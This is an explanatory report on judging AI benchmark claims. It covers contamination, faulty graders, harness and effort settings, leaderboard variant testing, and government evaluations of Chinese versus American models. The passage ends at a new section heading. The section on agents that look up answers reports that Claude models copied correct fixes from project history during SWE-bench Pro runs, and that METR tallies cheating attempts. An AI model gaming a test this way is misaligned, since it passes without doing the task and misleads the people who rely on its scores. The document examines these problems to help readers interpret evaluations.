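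Developers also choose what to measure. Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Scout model could accept inputs of 10 million tokens, but a model can accept a long text without understanding it. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that Scout scored 15.6 per cent on an outside test of questions about stories 120,000 tokens long, against 90.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another way to avoid an awkward result is to compare a model only with its predecessor. V4 Flash beat V3.2 in DeepSeek's own table, which is good evidence that DeepSeek has progressed but doesn't show how it compares with its rivals.

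Comparing the benchmark table with the one from the developer's previous launch shows whether the developer has dropped any tests. It may have a good reason for dropping a test, but it should explain it.

### Answers in the training data

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can score well by reproducing the answers. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. The fixes are public, so they could be in the model's training data.

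OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three models about the benchmark's problems for up to 15 turns each, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini did this when given only a task's identification code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting that wasn't in the bug report and correctly recalled which later version of the software had introduced it.

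This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI tested only American models, but Chinese developers train on the same public code, so there is no reason to expect their models to be less affected. In 2025, researchers gave a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series the first 60 per cent of each problem in the well-known MATH-500 test. The model completed more than half of the problems word for word, but none from a test published after its release.

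The easiest way for a reader to check a reported score is to compare it with the score on a fresh version of the same test. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because of concerns that models had seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. But 39 per cent is the better guide to how Astra would do with a recently published flaw.

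### Tests that mark answers wrongly

The same audit found that SWE-bench Verified often rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. One problem's hidden tests required a function with a particular name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. Other tests checked for features that weren't requested in the report.

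About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best published score was already near that ceiling, having risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. A score well above 84 per cent would suggest that the model knew or guessed details that the bug reports left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, and a team of engineers judged 249 broken. Five people reviewed each task for the team.

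The best score on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70 per cent, so models must be passing some of them. One reason is that some tests are too lenient. The engineers thought the tests for 9.4 per cent of all tasks would miss an incomplete fix. Models may have passed other broken tasks from memory or by a lucky guess. Marking errors can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and an outsider can't tell which effect is larger for a given model.

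Even a sound automated test may be less demanding than a real user. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had software maintainers review solutions that five models had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions.

### Agents that look up the answer

Models that can use a computer during a test sometimes find a way to pass without doing the task. SWE-bench Pro gave each model a copy of the software project with its full history of changes, which included the correct fix. According to VentureBeat, an audit by the company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had searched the history for the fix and copied it in more than 12 per cent of the runs it reviewed. Datacurve publishes a competing test, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in the finding. But Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench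 Pro from its rankings because of the same shortcut, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

A careful tester can prevent this. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the organization cuts off network access when it runs that test and deletes all project history after the date of the bug report. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore differ because only one tester took these precautions.

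How a tester counts attempts in which the model cheated can affect a score more than the model's ability does. METR (2026) estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It does not consider any of the three figures robust. A developer that quotes a single number from a test like this, without explaining how it treated cheating, leaves out most of the uncertainty.

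### One model, two harnesses

The software that runs a test, called the harness, passes the questions to the model, gives it tools, sets how much it can remember and marks the answers. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example. It is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the test, ran Astra on two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model has to choose which notes to keep between moves. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

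| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did on the standard harness at maximum effort. The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent.

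OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2. The two lower scores come from the standard harness, but OpenAI changed two settings for Astra, which it discloses in a footnote. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison with Sol without this caveat. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far ahead of the other two models. Opus 5 may also come close to the maximum with a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims to have reached 99.95 per cent with Opus 5, although this is the vendor's own result.

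The right score, 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depends on what the reader wants to know. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, while the one with OpenAI's features is closer to what a customer would get from the finished product. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

### Effort and repeated attempts

The ARC-AGI-3 results also show how much a score can depend on how long a model is allowed to think. On the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent across effort settings. OpenAI's table gives the highest score achieved at any effort setting, so a user who picks a lower setting may get much worse results.

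When a developer reports the highest of several results, the score also reflects some luck. Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft with an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published score of 99.9 per cent matches the result at high effort. OpenAI probably swapped in the better of the two. A model that scores higher with less effort is more likely to have been lucky than to really perform better at that setting. OpenAI also briefly raised Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, using an effort level that customers can't buy.

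Some tests allow several attempts per question and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. Sol solved 55.9 and 68.7 per cent. If Sol's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four, so it must have failed repeatedly on the same tasks. The single-attempt score is the better guide for users who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the four-attempt score is only meaningful to those who can.

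### Private testing before a release

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, ranks models by people's preferences. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered this leaderboard in second place. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" tuned to please human voters, with longer answers, more formatting and frequent emoticons. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators tested it, The Decoder reported. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. Meta denied boosting its scores artificially, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted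 that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini.

Meta had also privately tested 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The leaderboard's operators let developers test variants and publish only the one they preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they started the study because of their own experience with the leaderboard.

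A developer that submits many variants and publishes the best one benefits from luck, even if the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues measured this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and had similar margins of error, the best score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

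Arena disputes how much this matters. It calculates that a developer that tests 50 variants gains only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote. It also objects to a simulation in the paper that suggested gains of around 100 points, because the researchers chose the spread between variants themselves. The objection is fair, and the paper gives inconsistent estimates, with about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. The evidence therefore supports a gain from luck of 10 or 20 points soon after launch, which is enough to change a rank but too small to explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd. That fall came from submitting a different model.

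Singh and colleagues also found that developers can train for the leaderboard. They raised the share of Arena conversations in a small model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its results on other tasks barely improved. Arena replies that an AI model, not people, judges ArenaHard. Arena has since said that if a developer tested more than ten variants at once, it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in.

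### Tests that have become too easy

When every strong model scores above 90 per cent, a test can no longer separate them. Researchers call such a test saturated. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's table:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 98.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 97.5% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 97.5% | 55.8% |
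| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 97.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | Not given | 19.1% |

GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, has 198 questions, so the gap between the best and worst of these models is about five questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, beats both Claude models on GPQA Diamond but scores about a third as much as they do on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

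Many models score about 93 per cent on GPQA, so a developer that reports this score hasn't shown how its model ranks among them. The same problem could affect DeepSeek's estimate of how far V4 Pro lags behind the leading models, because the estimate relies on reasoning benchmarks. If models already score near the maximum on some of those benchmarks, the results make the gap look smaller than it is.

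### When the outside tester is at fault

Developers complain, often with good reason, that outsiders test their models badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. Replacing these two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the text it wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI argues that the new settings are the ones customers use.

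Meta made a similar argument in 2025, when its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed Llama 4's uneven results on companies that had not yet set up the models properly. At least one case lent his claim some support. Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong when they were phrased as "The best answer is A". After it accepted that wording, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on its index, while Maverick gained only one point.

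A developer's own tests of its rivals can go wrong in the same way. For one medical benchmark, OpenAI ran the Claude models and used one of its own models to mark the answers. When Fable 5.1's provider refused a question, an answer from Opus 5 was used instead. OpenAI also added instructions about writing clean code when it ran Astra on FrontierCode, a programming test. Astra led the Claude models by at most 3 points on that test. Hardware can also affect scores, and Moonshot ran some of Kimi K3's tests on weaker chips than the official set-up calls for.

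Testers can best guard against a faulty set-up by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 before publishing any scores of its own, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It also published the details of its hardware. If an outside score is far below the developer's and the tester hasn't done such a check, a faulty set-up is as likely an explanation as an inflated claim.

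### How to read a score table

1. Save a dated copy, because developers change their tables after publication.
2. Cross out the developer's internal tests, the rows without the strongest rival, and the tests on which every strong model scores above 90 per cent. Look up the rival's missing scores on the benchmark's own leaderboard.
3. Find out how many questions each remaining test has, and ignore any lead that a few questions could explain.
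4. Read the footnotes for the harness, the effort level and the number of attempts. Compare two scores only if these match, and check that the developer tested the version it sells.
5. Check when the questions became public. Give more weight to tests newer than the model's training data, and to those with unpublished questions.
6. For tests in which the model uses a computer, find out whether it could reach the answers and how the tester counted cheating.

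Step 2 cuts OpenAI's table from 40 rows to 13. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on 11 of these, but by less than 3 points on three of them. It trails on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests and which OpenAI did not run itself.

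## What independent tests show

Most of the faults in a launch table disappear when an outsider picks the questions and runs the model. For Chinese open-weight models, the most detailed tests of this kind come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department. It is separate from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit in the previous section. CAISI published the first of these evaluations in September 2025, explaining that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. By July 2026 it had covered models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

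### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI downloads the weights from Hugging Face and runs the model on its own cloud servers, so the developer never sees the questions and can't substitute a better version. To rule out a faulty set-up, CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings and reproduces a score that the developer published. CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's published score on GPQA Diamond.

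CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes further precautions. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. It tested a compressed version of the model, with parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its users. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, without which the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. These choices favour the developer, so the set-up is unlikely to explain a poor result.

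CAISI commits to its set of benchmarks before it sees any results. The V4 Pro evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Seven are public. The other two are held-out tests, whose questions a developer is unlikely to have trained on:

- **ARC-AGI-2 semi-private:** a set of abstract puzzles from ARC Prize. "Semi-private" means that a few outside companies may have seen the questions while testing their models.
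- **PortBench:** CAISI's own software test. The model gets a working command-line tool, a program that users control by typing, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden tests that the new version passes.

On tasks that require computer use, CAISI gives every model the same harness and token budget. The PortBench budget is 1 million weighted tokens, where each token the model writes counts in full and each token it reads counts for much less. CAISI suspects that its budgets, prompts and harness explain why its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

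### From nine scores to one

CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. The method treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question, and estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half of the time.

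If a model has probability p of completing a task, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success.

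V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 per cent chance. If V4 Pro has a 10 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 60 per cent chance.

No single benchmark in the evaluation shows a 14-fold gap, because that figure applies to one task at a time. A benchmark also includes tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail, which narrows the gap between their averages. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, the models solved 32 and 71 per cent of the tasks, a fivefold difference in odds.

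CAISI gives each score a 95 per cent margin of 28 points. According to CAISI, V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scores about 800, the best American score rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the margin equals about two weeks of progress, and the choice of tests makes a far larger difference.

### DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

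In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. CAISI also found that an American model of similar ability cost 35 per cent less to use than V3.1.

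Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, on 6 November. CAISI (2025) called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
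| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA | Science | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

CAISI's wording is a little harsher than its scores justify. It singled out cybersecurity and mathematics as areas of modest improvement, yet K2 Thinking gained 14 points on one of the two cybersecurity tests and about 7 points on both mathematics tests. On SMT 2025 it scored higher than GPT-5, though by less than one problem out of 58. The software engineering and Cybench scores fit CAISI's wording better, since K2 Thinking hardly improved on V3.1 and remained well behind GPT-5.

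### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, is the clearest comparison of a developer's own results with independent ones. DeepSeek had estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leaders. Its benchmark table was more favorable, and CAISI read it as showing V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In its own tests, CAISI found that the model was eight months behind.

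| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
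| Combined ability score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics. It fell far behind on PortBench, the abstract puzzles and the hacking puzzles, none of which DeepSeek included in its report. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so there is no sign that DeepSeek published false numbers. The two-month and eight-month figures differ because each side ran different tests.

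DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench, which is private, than on SWE-bench Verified, which is public and, as the previous section explained, contaminated. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model from OpenAI, dropped by 32 points, Opus 4.6 by 19 and GPT-5.5 by only 3. PortBench probably requires long, careful work that smaller or weaker models can't sustain, whoever trained them, so the drop alone doesn't show that DeepSeek's training data contained the public test's answers.

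V4 Pro did better on price. CAISI considered only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, comparable in both price and ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks that allowed a cost comparison, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. CAISI had found the opposite for V3.1 seven months earlier.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. On cybersecurity tests it was similar to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about four months before it.

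Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 60 for the older Opus 4.6. It did no better than V4 Pro, which scored 43.8, with a standard error of about 5 points on each score. Z.ai's claim referred to standard coding benchmarks and to models using similar numbers of tokens, so the PortBench results don't necessarily contradict it. But PortBench would have been more useful to a customer who wanted to know how the model would do on an unfamiliar job.

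Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.2 more favourably. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the model scored 51 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. That put it well ahead of V4 Pro, at 44, and close behind the leading American models, GPT-5.5 at 55 and Opus 4.8 at 56.

Two private security companies were also more impressed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models. They tested it on investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, whereas CAISI measured how well it could exploit vulnerabilities. A model can easily match the leading models on one of these skills and be months behind on another.

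### Kimi K3

CAISI and its British government counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026. The test covered only cybersecurity. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 was clearly weaker than the leading American models and stronger than GLM-5.2.

This evidence is much thinner than that in the earlier reports. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. K3's combined score comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the American models in the comparison were unnamed, so an outsider can't look up their release dates and work out a lag in months.

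The test also can't show how capable K3 is in general. The best evidence of that from July is a comparison of Moonshot's own results with outside rankings. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and Sol, so Moonshot's table gave roughly the right order for K3's closest rivals. But both comparisons rely mainly on public tests, and CAISI has not published a PortBench score for K3.

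### Tests since August 2026

As of early December 2026, CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of a newer Chinese model, so the outside evidence on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from private testers.

In August, the Japanese publisher Nikkei and the American company Weights & Biases ranked K3 sixth overall among the models they tested, ahead of Google's and xAI's models, according to UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. GLM-5.2 was 18th and MiniMax's M3 28th. K3 ranked ninth for software development but only 33rd for ethics and 70th for recognising inappropriate content, so its overall place depends on how much weight the ranking gives to safety.

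The same month, Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.3 a score of 60, level with K3 and just behind Claude Opus 5 at 63, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported. By late November, K3.1 Pro, then the best Chinese model on the index, scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it is very unlikely to have become 13 points worse. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the new ones. The gap between the best Chinese and American models therefore widened from a few points to 18 partly because Anthropic had released a stronger model and partly because the tests had changed.

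Tom's Hardware also forecast that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens export controls and American companies block distillation. The same article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

K3.1 Pro is another reason not to judge a whole model by a cybersecurity test. Moonshot says it removed cyber-related data from the model's training to avoid spreading hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, this lowered the model's score on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark from 90.5 to 81.0 per cent. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are right, a test like the one for K3 would now understate Moonshot's general progress.

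### Objections to CAISI's tests

Nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are fair or whether its hidden tests reject correct programs, a fault that OpenAI found in many SWE-bench tasks. In May, CAISI promised to publish fuller descriptions of PortBench and its statistical method, but the July report on GLM-5.2 still described both briefly. Publishing the tasks would ruin the test because developers could train on them, but CAISI could let another institute audit PortBench in private.

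V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, about as much as on PortBench. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from ARC Prize, which has no stake in the result. V4 Pro's weights are available, so anyone with enough hardware can also rerun the seven public benchmarks.

CAISI also belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. When it published the first evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI works closely with American developers too. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test models before release. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably has its own political agenda.

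Some people in government benefit when the gap looks small, though, including members of Congress who want to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that "near-frontier performance" is helping these models spread through the American economy. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many people in Washington still believe that China is catching up, so the measurements have had less political influence than one might expect.

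CAISI has also published results favorable to China. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model and GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in the world. Its findings also agree with those of the British institute. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The two institutes work together and share testing software, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected testers would be. If politics affects CAISI's work, the effect is more likely to appear in the wording, as with K2 Thinking, than in the scores.

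The choice of domains is a more serious objection. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight, but they don't influence the result equally. All four models in the V4 Pro table scored at least 90 per cent on every mathematics test. In item response theory, a task that every model solves gives almost no information about which model is better, so mathematics has little effect on the combined score. Cybersecurity, software engineering and abstract puzzles have the most effect, and these are V4 Pro's weakest areas. A harder mathematics test might have raised or lowered the eight-month estimate.

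GLM-5.2 was closer to the American leaders on cybersecurity than overall, so CAISI's interest in hacking doesn't necessarily exaggerate the lag. But the combined score leaves out much of what people use chatbots for, including writing, translation and working with images. A Chinese model could match its American rivals on those tasks, particularly in Chinese, without affecting the score.

### Other measures of the gap

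Epoch AI estimates the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure, citing a report by Mozilla. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind.

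Sebastian Raschka, the engineer who compared the designs of K3 and K3.1 Pro, uses one early version of an Artificial Analysis index throughout, so that changes to the index don't affect his comparisons. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he looks up the date a developer published a model's weights, then finds the first closed model that had scored at least as high. Most open-weight models were two to six months behind closed models when their weights came out.

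| Measured by | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five domains | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cybersecurity |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
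| HeadTopics, on Raschka's tracker | Open-weight and closed models, by date of weights | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

All of these measures show Chinese developers months behind American ones. They differ more on the trend. CAISI's chart for V4 Pro showed the American lead growing. The Decoder compared it with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a roughly constant gap.

Part of that disagreement may come from the choice of scale. Suppose an American model scores 60 per cent on a test and a Chinese model 50 per cent, and a year later they score 95 and 85. On an index built from percentages, the gap is ten points both times. On CAISI's scale, which uses odds, the gap grows, because the American model's odds of a correct answer go from 1.5 times the Chinese model's to 3.4 times. Neither scale is wrong, but two readers who each see only one of the charts could easily draw opposite conclusions.

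Public benchmarks also tend to overstate the ability of models whose developers aim for them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that scores on the Artificial Analysis index directly affect the share prices of Chinese AI companies, and that many developers buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. It describes this as normal across the industry, including for American models. But a company that is behind has more reason to do it, and it cannot target PortBench. That probably explains some of the difference between the eight-month lag CAISI reported for V4 Pro and the shorter lags reported elsewhere.

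Estimates also vary with how a gap in scores is converted into months. Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on its index. Epoch AI also finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because the leading score rises in jumps. If a closed model jumps far ahead and an open-weight model then closes only part of the gap, the open-weight model is a few months late but still many points behind.

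The lag also depends on the end date used. Raschka's tracker puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, counting to 4 November, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. Moonshot had offered the model through its own service since 24 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 53 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had yet beaten K3.1 Pro. A lag measured on release day therefore understates the average lag over the following months.

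The comparisons also cover different companies. Open-weight models include some from the United States, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and exclude closed Chinese ones. The lag for open-weight models is the right measure for forecasting when anyone in the world will be able to download a model with a given capability. Forecasting when a Chinese company will have that capability calls for the comparison by country, and CAISI's result suggests adding a few months for tasks unlike those in public benchmarks.

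### Which models lack an independent test

CAISI's method depends on having the weights, so it has not covered China's most important closed models, including Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, ByteDance's Doubao models and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. CAISI could test them as a paying customer, as it does with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it would have to send its private questions to servers that the Chinese developer controls. Artificial Analysis has included closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, in its index, but its tests rely mostly on public questions, the kind on which V4 Pro looked only two months behind.

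The measured lag is for the best Chinese models that outsiders can examine, and a better one inside ByteDance would shorten it.

Developers outside the United States and China get even less attention. CAISI's instructions cover American systems and those of "adversaries", so it has little reason to test Mistral's Large 4 or models from South Korea, Switzerland and India. Private leaderboards cover some of these models, but no outsider can test Aramco's Metabrain or Huawei's Pangu Ultra.

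Even Moonshot's K3 has no published government test outside cybersecurity, and K3.1 Pro has none of any kind. Its weights are public, so CAISI or anyone else with enough hardware could now run the same nine benchmarks on it as on V4 Pro.

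## Judging a new claim step by step: MiniMax M4

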